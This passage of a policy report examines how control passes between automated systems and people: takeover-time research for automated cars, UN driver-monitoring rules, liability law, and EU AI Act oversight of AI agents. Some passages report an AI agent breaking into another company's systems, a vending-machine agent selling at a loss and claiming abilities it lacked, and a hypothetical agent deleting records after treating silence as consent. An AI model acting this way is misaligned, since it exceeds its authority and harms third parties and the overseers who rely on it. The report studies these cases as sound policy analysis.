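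Drivers also take over more slowly when they have more time. Zhang and colleagues found that takeovers were generally slower but better with larger time budgets, meaning more time between the request and the moment the car reaches its limit. In a 2024 experiment by Wu and colleagues, the mean takeover time rose from 2.07 seconds with a three-second budget to 3.47 seconds with an eleven-second one. The short takeover times in many studies are therefore partly due to short deadlines.

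In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Eriksson and Stanton asked 26 drivers on a simulated motorway to take over with no deadline and no emergency. The drivers took between about 2 and 26 seconds. Some of the slower ones could surely have hurried, but most handoffs in ordinary use should also be free of emergencies, such as when a known exit is coming up. A driver who finishes a sentence before looking up is then behaving reasonably. In related work the same year, Eriksson and Stanton warned that seven seconds might be too short for most drivers in real takeovers.

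### Real roads and simulators

Favarò and colleagues (2019) examined 1,143 takeovers in real cars from four manufacturers. The mean takeover time for each manufacturer ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. Liang and colleagues calculate an overall mean of 1.14 seconds, less than half of Zhang's average.

The real-road cases came from tests of prototype cars, whose drivers are paid to watch the road and expect the system to fail. A car owner may be watching a film instead. Because the two sets of figures differ in both the setting and the kind of driver, they don't show that people are twice as fast on real roads, or how much a simulator distorts the result. The missing field data from BMW's and Mercedes-Benz's level 3 cars would help most.

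Drivers in a simulator can't be injured, so they don't feel the fear that makes some drivers freeze and others swerve on a real road. This could make them either slower or faster to respond than real drivers. Two other differences probably make them faster. Participants know they are in an experiment about automated cars, and most can guess that they will be asked to take over. A session is also too short to produce the trust that builds up over a year in which the car has never needed help.

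### Do these results support ten seconds?

Researchers who tested fixed time budgets have recommended anything from 5 to 15 seconds. Melcher and colleagues (2015) gave drivers ten seconds at 100 km/h, and the drivers took between 1.4 and 6.7 seconds to take over, with a median of 3.5. Wan and Wu (2018) tried budgets from 3 to 60 seconds and considered ten acceptable. Liang and colleagues averaged the results of such studies and got a takeover time of 2.65 seconds, plus another 6.00 seconds that drivers needed after their first input. The total, 8.65 seconds, is slightly below the regulation's minimum.

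Ten seconds is therefore defensible for most drivers in most of the situations researchers have tested. But it would not reliably give everyone enough time to respond, given the skewed distribution and the times Eriksson and Stanton recorded without a deadline.

The regulation doesn't need such a guarantee, because the car begins to stop if the driver hasn't responded when the waiting time ends. At 130 km/h, this gives the driver about nine more seconds, so one who needs twelve seconds in total causes some unnecessary braking. In a typical experiment, a driver who hasn't responded when the time budget runs out hits an obstacle. The evidence supports ten seconds as a minimum for a car that can also stop by itself, but gives much less support to a ten-second countdown with no fallback if the person doesn't respond.

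A longer time budget would help slow drivers, but Huang and Pitts (2022) pointed out that drivers may take a very early request for a false alarm and ignore it. Liang and colleagues describe an inverted U, in which results improve as the budget grows beyond the time a driver needs, then worsen when it becomes unnecessarily long. They base this on a qualitative reading of the studies and don't calculate where the peak lies. Preferences also vary, and older people in one study preferred 45 seconds to 15.

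They propose an adaptive budget, in which the car predicts how long this driver will need in this traffic and adds a buffer. Sensors on the wheel and pedals give well-tested evidence of physical readiness, but methods for measuring what the driver is thinking are still experimental. An adaptive budget would also be hard for an approval authority to test, because the right amount of time would change from moment to moment. A fixed legal minimum that lets manufacturers give drivers more time captures some of the benefit and is easier to check.

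### Keeping the driver ready throughout

UN Regulation No. 171 instead requires the car to keep the driver's attention from lapsing. It covers "driver control assistance systems", the level 2 products to which BMW and Mercedes have turned. Because drivers must supervise these systems throughout, the regulation has no waiting period in which they may finish another activity. The car must check that the driver is paying attention and act if not.

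The original version of *UN Regulation No 171*, published in the Official Journal of the European Union (2024), has been in force since September 2024. The car must monitor whether the driver's hands are on the wheel and whether their eyes, or sometimes head, are turned towards something relevant to driving. Looking at the dashboard doesn't count. Looking away above 10 km/h triggers the following sequence.

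| Time since the driver looked away | What the car must have done by then |
|---|---|
| 5 s | Displayed a request to look at the road, adding a sound or vibration unless the driver has certainly seen it |
| 8 s | Made the request stronger, always with a sound or vibration |
| 13 s | Told the driver to take over the steering immediately |
| 18 s | Begun its response to an unavailable driver, which ends in a safe stop |

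When a driver lets go of the wheel, the car issues the first request to hold it after five seconds, or up to ten if the driver's eyes are on the road. It must strengthen the request within another ten seconds and begin the stopping response within ten more. The stopping response therefore begins at most 25 seconds after the driver lets go, or 30 if the driver's eyes are on the road.

These are all deadlines for the car to act, whereas the ten seconds for automated lane keeping is the earliest that car may normally begin to stop. The rules differ because a level 3 car watches the road itself and can drive safely while it waits, so the rule gives the driver time to respond. A level 2 car relies on the driver to watch the road and may not recognise a hazard, so every second without a supervisor adds risk. At 130 km/h, it can travel 650 metres in the 18 seconds before it must begin to stop.

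A car that can change lanes by itself or with the driver's confirmation must also be able to move towards a slower or emergency lane as it stops on a motorway, where this is possible and safe. If inattention triggers the stopping response more than once, the driver must lose access to the system until the next engine start.

The regulation also covers cars that propose a lane change and ask the driver to confirm it, which is similar to an approval prompt. If the driver does not answer, the car must not change lanes. Even after the driver confirms, the car may go ahead only if the reason for the lane change still exists and the path is clear.

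### What a camera can't see

The weakness of these checks is that they detect only where a person is looking. The regulation's introduction describes driver monitoring as "currently not capable of directly assessing cognitive disengagement". It also warns that the better a system works, the less closely its driver is likely to supervise it. Bainbridge made much the same point about industrial plants.

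Responding to a warning doesn't prove attention either. A glance back at the road must last at least 200 milliseconds to count, and longer if the situation requires it. Feng gives the example of a car that approaches roadworks and prompts its driver to pause a film and look ahead. The driver glances up and replies, "I'm ready," which may mean that the driver has understood the road layout or is merely being cooperative. Because the car prompted the glance, it reveals less about what the driver would have noticed without a prompt.

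A revised text published in September (Official Journal of the European Union, 2025) is meant to close some of these gaps. If a driver looks back at the road after a warning and then looks away again for at least one second within the next two seconds, the car must immediately repeat the warning. The system must also be designed so that drivers can't satisfy a hands-on request with a quick tap on the wheel.

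The same text lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways at up to 130 km/h. In return, it shortens the time they may look away at higher speeds. The limit is still 5 seconds up to 60 km/h, then falls steadily to 3.5 seconds at 130 km/h. The car must also issue a warning if the driver's gaze hasn't moved for a significant time, since somebody staring ahead may not be taking anything in. When the car detects that the driver's hands will be needed, it must prompt the driver to put them back on the wheel at least five seconds in advance. That is half the minimum wait in automated lane keeping, because this driver is assumed to have been watching all along.

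### The European Transport Safety Council's objections

The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a Brussels road safety group, has criticised the regulation since before its adoption. Mütze (2024), in *New Driver Monitoring Requirements for Assisted Driving*, welcomed it as a clear improvement on the older rules, which checked only for hands on the wheel and let drivers take them off for a full minute, or two kilometres at 120 km/h. But he objected to letting drivers look away for five seconds. A 2006 study of everyday driving had found that glances away from the road of more than two seconds at least doubled the risk of a crash or near-crash. Mütze wanted a limit of two seconds, or failing that 3.5, the normal maximum above 50 km/h in the EU's general rules on distraction warnings.

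The comparison with the 2006 study is imperfect because cars of that period did not steer themselves, so nothing controlled lane position during a two-second glance. But Mütze also cites research in which drivers experienced with assistance systems were almost twice as likely to be distracted when the systems were on. If assistance makes each glance safer but leads people to look away more often and for longer, it could raise or lower the overall risk. That uncertainty is a reason for a cautious limit, though not specifically for two seconds.

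ETSC got part of what it wanted. It proposed the rule that looking at the dashboard doesn't count as watching the road, and the 3.5-second limit now applies at 130 km/h when the driver's hands are off the wheel, but the limit is still five seconds at every speed when they are on it.

Its second objection is to the growing range of things the car may do. In January 2025, the Netherlands, Sweden, Norway and the UK questioned the safety of hands-off driving and of lane changes that the car decides on itself, according to ETSC's *UN working party cautious on driving features* (2025). They wanted more data before discussing whether to allow the two together. A year later the working party endorsed the combination on motorways. The new rules also let cars begin manoeuvres by themselves on other roads if the driver's hands stay on the wheel. UNECE's *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June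 2026)* (2026) records the adoption of this second set of changes.

ETSC's *Briefing* (2026) argues that such cars require people to watch a machine for long periods and then intervene instantly, which people do badly. At a roundabout or pedestrian crossing, a driver whose foot is not already on the brake may have almost no chance to override the car. The driver remains legally responsible for all of the driving even as the car does more of it.

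### How regulators responded

UNECE defends the regulation on the grounds that mandatory warnings keep drivers engaged and that manufacturers must tell buyers about the system's limits, including in advertising and at dealerships (reprinted in part in Connected Automated Driving's *New DCAS regulation adopted by UNECE*). The original announcement also emphasised that drivers had to keep their hands on the wheel (ERTICO, *New UN regulation paves the way*), a safeguard that the 2025 changes removed on motorways.

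Regulators do not seem to have answered ETSC directly, but they did answer governments with similar concerns. UNECE's *ADAS task force status report to GRVA* (2026) includes the minutes of the January 2026 meeting, where China's representative asked whether there was evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough, and Norway's raised a similar question. The chair of the task force that drafted the changes replied that each new version added uses and was not meant to correct safety deficiencies in the previous one. The chair of the working party added that the regulation was expected to improve safety and invited delegations to send data.

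This explains why the regulation keeps changing, but it doesn't answer China's question. A plan to add features in stages is cautious only if somebody checks the results of each stage before the next begins. Norway welcomed the improved driver monitoring but recorded reservations, because the new features might bring assisted driving too close to automated driving.

Better data may come from the latest rule changes, which, according to UNECE's *UN R171* (2026), include mandatory reporting of safety-critical events to approval authorities and periodic reports with specified data. ETSC wants an EU agency to receive such reports, investigate crashes independently and publish its findings. Its *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026) contrasts this with the United States, where manufacturers must report crashes to a federal agency that can order recalls.

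### Returning to interrupted computer work

A driver who takes over has to understand a few hundred metres of road, nearly all of it visible through the windscreen, while the user of an AI agent may have to reconstruct an hour of work. For example, a developer whose agent requests approval to delete old records from a shared database needs to know which tests failed, what the agent has already changed, and why it attributes the failures to the records. Most of that information is not visible when the approval prompt appears.

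The closest evidence comes from research on interruptions, most of which predates AI agents. In *Disruption and Recovery of Computing Tasks*, Iqbal and Horvitz (2007) logged the computer use of 27 people at Microsoft for two weeks. After dealing with an email or message alert, people took another 10 to 15 minutes on average to return to focused work on the task they had left. In 27% of task suspensions, they took more than two hours to resume the task. Part of the delay came from visits to other programs, so the figures don't isolate the time people needed to remember what they were doing.

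Parnin and Rugaber's *Resumption Strategies for Interrupted Programming Tasks* (2011) comes nearer to that. They analysed about 10,000 recorded sessions from more than 80 programmers. Programmers started editing within a minute of resuming work in only about a tenth of the sessions. They usually looked through several parts of the code first, apparently to rebuild their picture of the task. Like a driver's first steering input, the first edit shows that somebody has begun to act, but not that they have understood the problem.

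Even interruptions of a few seconds can cause mistakes. In *Momentary Interruptions Can Derail the Train of Thought* (2014), Altmann, Trafton and Hambrick occasionally interrupted people who were working through a fixed sequence of steps on a computer. Interruptions averaging 2.8 seconds doubled the rate at which people lost their place in the sequence, and those averaging 4.4 seconds tripled it. This was an artificial laboratory task, but it suggests that answering an agent's prompt can cause mistakes in whatever else the user was doing.

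This is thin evidence for a rule about agents. The people in all three studies were returning to their own work and remembered at least some of what they had done and why. An agent's user returns to decisions the agent made, which probably takes longer. A good summary from the agent might shorten that time, but an inaccurate one could lead the user to resume quickly with a wrong understanding. None of the studies measured how long a person needs to review an agent's work well enough to catch a mistake, which is the figure a legislator would most want.

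The studies suggest that people more often need minutes than seconds to get back into a complicated task. In ten seconds, the developer could find the "approve" button but would probably not have time to check who else uses the records.

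## Who is responsible while control is changing hands?

Suppose the developer clicks "approve" after ten seconds, and another team needed the deleted records. Hardly any law directly addresses who is responsible for that click, but road traffic law has had to settle a similar question about drivers who take over late, badly or not at all. UK law specifies in detail when responsibility passes to the driver, while Germany leaves more to the courts. In aviation, the pilot remains responsible throughout.

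### The UK: an immunity that runs out

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 creates a legal role called the "user-in-charge". The Act's *Part 2 Criminal liability for vehicle use* (2024) defines this as someone who is in the car and in a position to control it, but isn't controlling it because an authorised self-driving feature is engaged. A user-in-charge commits no offence arising from the way the car drives (section 47), so the person in the driving seat is not guilty if the car runs a red light. The immunity does not cover the person's own condition or qualifications, so a drunk or unlicensed user can still be prosecuted.

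The immunity can end after a transition demand, a term the Act shares with the UN regulation. Section 7 tells the government to set requirements designed to secure five things, as far as it considers reasonably practicable:

- Anyone who might legally be the user-in-charge, including a person with a disability, can perceive the demand.
- The person has long enough to prepare to take control and then to take it.
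- The car keeps driving itself safely and legally in the meantime.
- A further signal tells the person that the time is up.
- The car copes safely if the person never takes over.

The section calls this interval the "transition period" but does not specify its length in seconds. The car must keep driving until the period ends. The period is also the person's deadline for taking over, because their immunity stops when it ends. The ten seconds in the UN regulation set only how long the car must keep driving. If the UK also chose ten seconds, a driver who needed twelve would be exposed to prosecution for the last two, so evidence about how long slow drivers need to take over would bear on criminal liability.

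The Act softens this deadline in two ways. First, under section 48(2), a driver who ignores the demand keeps the immunity after the period ends if the offence results from the car's failure to cope with the missed handoff, for example if it swerves into the next lane when it should have stopped safely. Second, section 47(3) protects a driver who has taken over if the offence results from what the car did earlier, for example if the car swerves, the driver takes over, and the crash comes a second later. This protection does not apply if the driver's own conduct since taking over also contributed to the offence by falling below the standard of a careful and competent driver in those circumstances.

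A driver who claims the immunity must prove that it applied, which includes proving that the transition period had not ended (section 51). The rule on failed fallbacks is more generous to the driver, who only has to produce enough evidence to raise the issue. The prosecution must then disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. In either case the best evidence will probably be the car's log, which comes from equipment the manufacturer designed.

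Some duties stay with the person throughout. It is an offence to engage the system when it would be obvious to a competent and careful user that the car's condition made this dangerous. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or life if somebody dies. This duty applies when the system is switched on, when the person is almost certainly paying attention. A user who then climbs into the back seat loses the immunity for what the car does next, because they are no longer in a position to take control, but the Act still treats them as the driver.

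All this concerns criminal law. Compensation is handled separately, with insurers paying the victims of automated vehicles under a 2018 Act, according to the law firm Shoosmiths. The 2024 Act also makes an "authorised self-driving entity", such as the manufacturer, responsible for how the car drives.

There is no body of case law on these rules yet. According to the official text of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the sections creating the immunity were not in force at royal assent. The government later asked for views on users-in-charge and transition demands in *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework*.

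### Germany and China: the driver stays the driver

German law has no such immunity. Under section 1a(4) of the Road Traffic Act, as reprinted by the legal publisher Haufe, anyone who activates an automated driving function and uses it to control the car counts as the driver, even without touching the wheel.

Section 1b then reduces this driver's duties. *Autonomes Fahren* (2026), by the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, the German parliament's research service, explains that the driver may turn away from the traffic. But the driver must take over without delay when the system requests it, and also when the driver notices, or ought to have noticed, that the conditions for using the system no longer hold. If heavy snow begins to fall and the car wrongly fails to request a takeover, a German driver absorbed in a book may be at fault for not looking up, whereas a British user-in-charge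 would keep the immunity because the car had issued no demand.

According to a Deutscher Bundestag document, "without delay" means without culpable hesitation, and whether a driver has met that standard depends on the individual case. This is fairer to slow drivers than a fixed deadline, since someone who spends six seconds making sense of roadworks may be blameless, but it is also less predictable. The German consumer federation (vzbv) complained in *Rechtssicher Fahren mit automatisierten Fahrzeugen* (2017) that the draft law similarly did not define when a takeover request from the machine counted as timely.

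Crash victims can be compensated before anyone establishes whether the driver or the automation was at fault. The car's keeper, usually its owner, is liable even without being at fault, and a defect in the automation normally doesn't remove that liability. The law also presumes that the driver was at fault, but the driver can rebut this by showing proper care. The keeper's insurer pays the victim directly and may then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. Cars must store the times of takeover requests so that investigators can tell whether the driver responded late or the system failed. But the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages report that insurers' claims often fail, because software faults are hard to prove and access to the data is limited. The keeper's insurer can therefore end up bearing the cost of a fault in the automation.

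China has taken a similar line on assisted driving. In February 2026 its Supreme People's Court published a guiding case, which lower courts are supposed to consult, about a drunk man who turned on his car's assisted driving, used a device that imitated hands on the wheel, and went to sleep in the passenger seat. He was still legally the driver and was convicted of dangerous driving. The court also issued an opinion on AI disputes in 2026, and a revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law is in draft. The revision could matter more for handoffs, because an immunity like the British one would normally require legislation.

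### The pilot in command

Under US aviation law, responsibility stays with the pilot in command when control passes to or from the autopilot. Under 14 CFR 91.3, the pilot in command is "directly responsible for, and is the final authority as to," the operation of the aircraft. The rule makes no exception for periods when the autopilot is flying.

| | Before a request | While the machine waits | After the waiting time |
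|---|---|---|---|
| **UK user-in-charge** | Immune from driving offences | Still immune | Answers as the driver, unless the car's fallback fails |
| **German driver** | May look away, but must act on obvious problems | Must take over without culpable hesitation | The same duty continues |
| **US pilot in command** | Responsible | Responsible; the autopilot may not wait at all | Responsible |

The pilot's responsibility comes with matching powers, since paragraph (b) lets the pilot break any of the operating rules as far as necessary in an emergency that requires immediate action. The rule also does not clear the manufacturer. In 2021, US prosecutors charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the FAA over the 737 MAX. An ordinary user of an AI agent often has much less power over the machine than a pilot does, so a law that copied only the sentence about responsibility would copy the harshest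 part of the arrangement.

### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named this danger in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. She argued that the human nearest to a highly automated system can similarly absorb the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it. That person had only limited control over what happened, but is the most visible participant and the easiest to fault. She drew the idea from accidents including Three Mile Island and Air France flight 447, where public accounts focused on operators' mistakes and gave less weight to the systems that had made those mistakes more likely.

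Flight 447 isn't a fair test of the theory, because she based it partly on that crash. A better test is the crash in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018, when an Uber test car driving itself killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The operator in the driving seat, Rafaela Vasquez, had been streaming a television programme on a phone.

According to the NTSB's 2019 report on the crash, the system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept changing its classification of her and never identified her as a pedestrian. About 1.2 seconds before the impact, it recognised an emergency. Uber had programmed it to delay braking for one second at that point, to avoid reacting to false alarms, so the warning reached Vasquez with 0.2 seconds left. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own system was driving, and a few months earlier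 it had cut each car's crew from two people to one.

Only Vasquez faced criminal charges. A county prosecutor found no basis for charging Uber in 2019. Vasquez was charged with negligent homicide in 2020, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. So far, this matches Elish's theory.

But the theory fits less well on control, because the NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Vasquez's whole job was to watch the road, and the NTSB put her distraction first in its statement of probable cause. It also listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and failure to deal with complacency as contributing factors. Uber reached a civil settlement with Herzberg's family. The crumple zone theory fits the criminal case, where the penalties were personal, much better than it fits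 the investigation or the settlement.

A common reply to Elish is that users must keep some duty, because people who can't be blamed will stop paying attention. This is partly right, since a driver who faces no consequences may well ignore a takeover request. But in the Tempe case, Vasquez was under a legal duty the whole time and watched the phone anyway. The threat of prosecution doesn't remove the limits on vigilance that Bainbridge described.

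The reply is much stronger for some duties than for others. A duty to check the car before setting off, stay sober or respond to a loud signal can change behaviour, because people are able to do these things. A duty to watch continuously for a failure that almost never happens mostly determines who is punished afterwards. Manufacturers respond to incentives too, and a company that can count on the user being blamed has less reason to fix a warning that comes 0.2 seconds before a crash.

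### Who answers for a click on "approve"?

An AI agent can't be sued or fined, so someone else has to be responsible for what it does. The American Law Institute's 2006 restatement of US agency law treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it, so an AI agent is not an "agent" in the legal sense.

Courts and tribunals have mostly refused to let companies avoid liability by blaming their software. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot wrongly told a customer that passengers could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay about C$812. The small-claims decision doesn't bind other courts, but its principle applies easily to a company whose AI agent sends a false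 message or places a wrong order.

*Moffatt* concerned the company that deployed the software. Two US cases involved claims against suppliers. In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), a federal judge in California let a job applicant's discrimination claim proceed on the theory that Workday, whose software screened candidates, had acted as the employers' agent because they had given it part of the job of rejecting people. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), brought by the mother of a boy who had died by suicide after using a chatbot app, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over the app's design to proceed. Both were early rulings that let claims continue without deciding whether the supplier was liable.

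None of the three involved an approval prompt, so applying them to the deleted database records takes some guesswork. If the records belonged to an outside supplier, the web shop would probably be liable to that supplier, because the shop's employee used the tool at work. The click makes the supplier's claim easier to prove, since it shows that a person at the web shop authorised the deletion. If the web shop then tried to recover its loss from the AI company, the click would weaken its claim, because the AI company would argue that the user saw the prompt and agreed.

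The strength of that argument should depend on what the prompt contained. US product liability law recognises inadequate warnings as a type of defect. A prompt that read "Run database clean-up?" gave the user little chance to see that other teams' data was at stake. The decision would be much more the user's own if the prompt had included the table's name, a warning that the deletion was permanent and a list of the other teams with access. Similarly, under the UK Act, only a demand that meets the official requirements can end a driver's immunity.

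A missed request is different, because the user has authorised nothing. If the agent waits, the only loss is delay. If it treats silence as consent and deletes the records, the AI company cannot cite a click as approval, but it may cite a setting the user chose weeks earlier that allowed the agent to continue after a timeout. Choosing that setting is closer to the British offence of switching on a car in a dangerous state, where the fault lies in the original decision. It would be reasonable to blame the user only if the danger had been obvious when they made that choice.

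Product liability law also wouldn't cover many of the losses that agents cause. US courts generally don't compensate purely financial loss in product cases. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which member states must adopt into national law by 9 December 2026, expressly treats software as a product and covers destroyed data, but only data not used for professional purposes, so the web shop's records would not qualify. The shop's claim would rest mainly on its contract with the AI company, which the AI company probably wrote.

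### The SAFE AI Act and its rivals

In the United States, several proposals would change who pays. The most ambitious is in the SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan bill still in draft. The announcement of its outline mentioned civil penalties for violations but not liability to people harmed (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the discussion draft would also hold AI developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties.

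In the case of the deleted records, "unintended" and "third parties" would need careful definition. An outside supplier is clearly a third party, but another team at the same web shop probably isn't, and the user who suffers a loss certainly isn't. It is also unclear whether an action is still unintended once someone has approved it. The user meant to fix the tests and did click the button, but never meant to destroy data that others needed. If approval always made an action "intended", AI companies could escape liability by asking permission for everything, and users would face even more prompts. A rule based on whether the user had a fair chance to understand the consequences would remove most of the incentive to ask so often.

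Other federal proposals differ on who should be liable. The RISE Act would give developers a conditional shield from lawsuits in exchange for transparency, while professionals who use AI would stay liable (VentureBeat, 2025). This comes close to writing a crumple zone into law, although a doctor or lawyer at least has the expertise to check an answer. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AI LEAD Act* has separate sections on developer liability, deployer liability, and unconscionable contract terms that limit liability. More recent proposals lean towards making developers pay. The CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue them, according to Wu's *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (2026). Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that some senators want both the makers and the users of advanced models to face civil and criminal liability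 for misuse.

The sharpest disagreement is over whether taking care should be a defence at all. Liability in negligence depends on whether somebody took reasonable care, but Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, questions whether that test is adequate if agents can harm outsiders even when everyone has been careful. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*, would apply the rules for ultrahazardous activities such as blasting, under which whoever carries out the activity pays for the harm however careful they were. He wrote after an OpenAI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and OpenAI took nearly a week to realise that it was responsible. Nobody had approved the break-in or missed a request to approve it, so no rule about handoffs could have settled who should pay.

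Two model bills from the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, show what the choice would mean for approval prompts. Under the product liability bill (2026), a court deciding whether a model is defective would consider human control mechanisms among other factors, so a well-designed prompt would help the developer's defence. The strict liability bill (2026) covers catastrophic harm, and victims would not have to prove an absence of human control. A prompt would then help the developer only if it prevented the catastrophe. It seems sensible to use both rules, each for its own scale of harm, because a user can fairly share responsibility for a deleted database table but hardly for an attack on a power grid.

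Liability of any kind applies only after damage has occurred. Ramakrishnan (2026) argues that relying on it alone is inadequate for the most advanced models and in some respects perverse, particularly because society depends on developers to discover the risks. He wants government bodies or neutral experts to check in advance that developers are investigating and reducing those risks. For approval prompts, that would mean examining the information in the prompt before any user clicks on it.

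## What do existing laws and products require of AI agents?

The main binding law that covers AI agents is the EU AI Act, whose Article 14 sets rules for human oversight. Article 14 gives the person overseeing a high-risk AI system several powers, including a way to stop it, but leaves out most of the handoff sequence. It won't apply until December 2027 at the earliest, and many specialised agents will probably fall outside it even then.

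### Article 14 and the five steps

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the provider, the company that puts a high-risk system on the market, to design it so that people can "effectively" oversee it during use (paragraph 1). The aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights (paragraph 2). Oversight must match the system's risks, autonomy and context (paragraph 3). The provider can build the oversight measures into the system or specify them for the deployer, the organisation that uses it. Paragraph 4 lists what the overseer must be able to do.

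| Step in a handoff | What Article 14 provides | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise a limit | The overseer can understand the system's limitations and monitor it for anomalies (4a) | Any duty on the system to detect that it has reached a limit |
| Signal | Suitable interface tools (1) | A handoff request |
| Wait | Nothing | A waiting time |
| Receive a human response | The overseer can interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system (4c to 4e) | Any check that the overseer is available |
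| Fall back | The system halts "in a safe state" when somebody stops it (4e) | What happens when nobody does |

The article is most detailed about the human response, and all the powers it grants assume that somebody is already watching. If it applied to the coding agent that is about to delete old database records, a developer at the screen could read the plan, refuse the deletion or press stop, but one who was at lunch would have no way of knowing when to use those powers.

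The stop button is the most demanding requirement on the list, because a provider can't meet it by cutting the agent off at an arbitrary point. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) doubt that a safe halt is always possible, because rolling an agent back requires a defined safe state, which may not exist after an irreversible action. They also argue that the article naively assumes that overseers can follow an agent's behaviour as it happens. Their point about irreversible actions is a stronger objection to undoing than to halting, since an agent that can't recall a sent email can usually still stop before sending the next one.

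Point (b) of paragraph 4 requires only that overseers can "remain aware" of automation bias. The car rules are stricter because they require the car to check where the driver is looking.

Only paragraph 5 specifies what happens when no human responds, and it covers a single use. When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, the deployer may not act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can waive the two-person check for police, migration, border and asylum authorities if they consider it disproportionate. Still, the paragraph shows that EU lawmakers can write a rule that treats the lack of a human response as a refusal.

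Article 15, on accuracy and robustness, comes closer to requiring a fallback. High-risk systems must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and providers may achieve this through backup or "fail-safe plans" (quoted in Gardhouse et al.). The word "may" makes these plans optional. They also respond only to faults, and it isn't clear that a user's failure to answer a prompt counts as one.

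The word "effectively" in Article 14 could fill some of the gaps. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) argues that sending every action to a human reviewer would satisfy the letter of the article while defeating its purpose. It probably wouldn't satisfy the letter either, because the article requires effective oversight, and a reviewer who receives hundreds of requests a day isn't overseeing anything effectively. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) relies on the same word to argue that providers must do more than let people react to what an agent does. By similar reasoning, nobody can effectively oversee an agent that works alone for an hour unless it alerts them when it needs a decision. A court could therefore interpret the article as requiring agents to request a handoff, though it would have much more trouble interpreting it as requiring a specific number of seconds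 for the handoff or a particular fallback.

Deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, monitor the system, and suspend it if certain risks arise. But Gardhouse and colleagues find no clear duty on deployers to put the provider's oversight measures into practice, so good controls might go unused. Deployers must also follow the instructions for use, which might cover a simple measure such as keeping a prompt switched on, but Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that this duty extends to anything complex.

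### Which agents the Act reaches

The Act has no separate category for agents. The European Commission's guidance page *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* says the general definitions already cover them, but describes the Commission's thinking as preliminary. An agent is subject to Article 14 only if it is high-risk. It is high-risk if it is a regulated product that needs a third-party assessment, or a safety component of one, or if its intended purpose is on a list of uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes.

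That list includes agents that screen job applicants, but not agents sold only for repairing software tests. It also leaves out agents that run shops, although Gardhouse and colleagues open their paper with one that did this badly. The AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine for a month. Claude sold metal cubes below cost, gave large discounts to employees who asked for them, and proposed delivering products in person in a blue blazer and red tie. Anthropic improved the system, but a later version at the Wall Street Journal lost over $1,000 and gave away a games console. The sums were trivial, but an agent that offers to make deliveries in person when it has no body is unlikely to ask for help when it should.

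General-purpose agents are harder to classify because their makers sell them for almost anything. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would count such a system as high-risk if the provider presents it as broadly applicable and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service wouldn't be enough if the advertising contradicted the exclusion. On this reading, an all-purpose office agent could come under Article 14 because its maker didn't rule out using it for hiring decisions.

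The draft also rules out two ways of avoiding high-risk classification. A provider can't take a system off the high-risk list simply by adding a human approval step, according to the European Commission's chapter on the eight areas. The person's role matters only as evidence that the system's task is minor, such as preparing a file for somebody else to assess. If several agents work together towards a high-risk purpose, the authorities would assess them as one system, so a company couldn't avoid the classification by splitting a hiring tool into four harmless-looking parts.

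The European Commission published the draft guidelines for consultation on 19 May 2026. Even the final version won't be binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

A customer can also turn an ordinary agent into a high-risk one. If the web shop used its general office agent to rank job applicants, which the agent's maker had not intended, the shop would take on the duties of a provider. Under the 2026 amendments, the maker would then have to share technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that the maker avoids this duty if it has clearly specified that nobody should adapt the system for high-risk use. In that case, the shop would have to design oversight for a system it didn't build, with no right to the maker's help.

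According to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), transparency duties still apply to agents outside the high-risk category. These include telling people when they are dealing with an AI system and marking synthetic content in a machine-readable form. The duties protect the people an agent interacts with, but they do not determine when the agent must consult the person it works for.

A voluntary Code of Practice covers the models that agents run on. Gardhouse and colleagues count 24 signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google but not Meta. The code requires developers of the most capable models to assess the risk of losing control of them, and treats a lack of human oversight as one source of that risk. It gives little guidance on how to address a lack of oversight and doesn't discuss measures such as emergency stops.

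### The new timetable

The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026. In June the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems in the eight areas and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The Council, which represents the member states, gave final approval on 29 June, as EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported.

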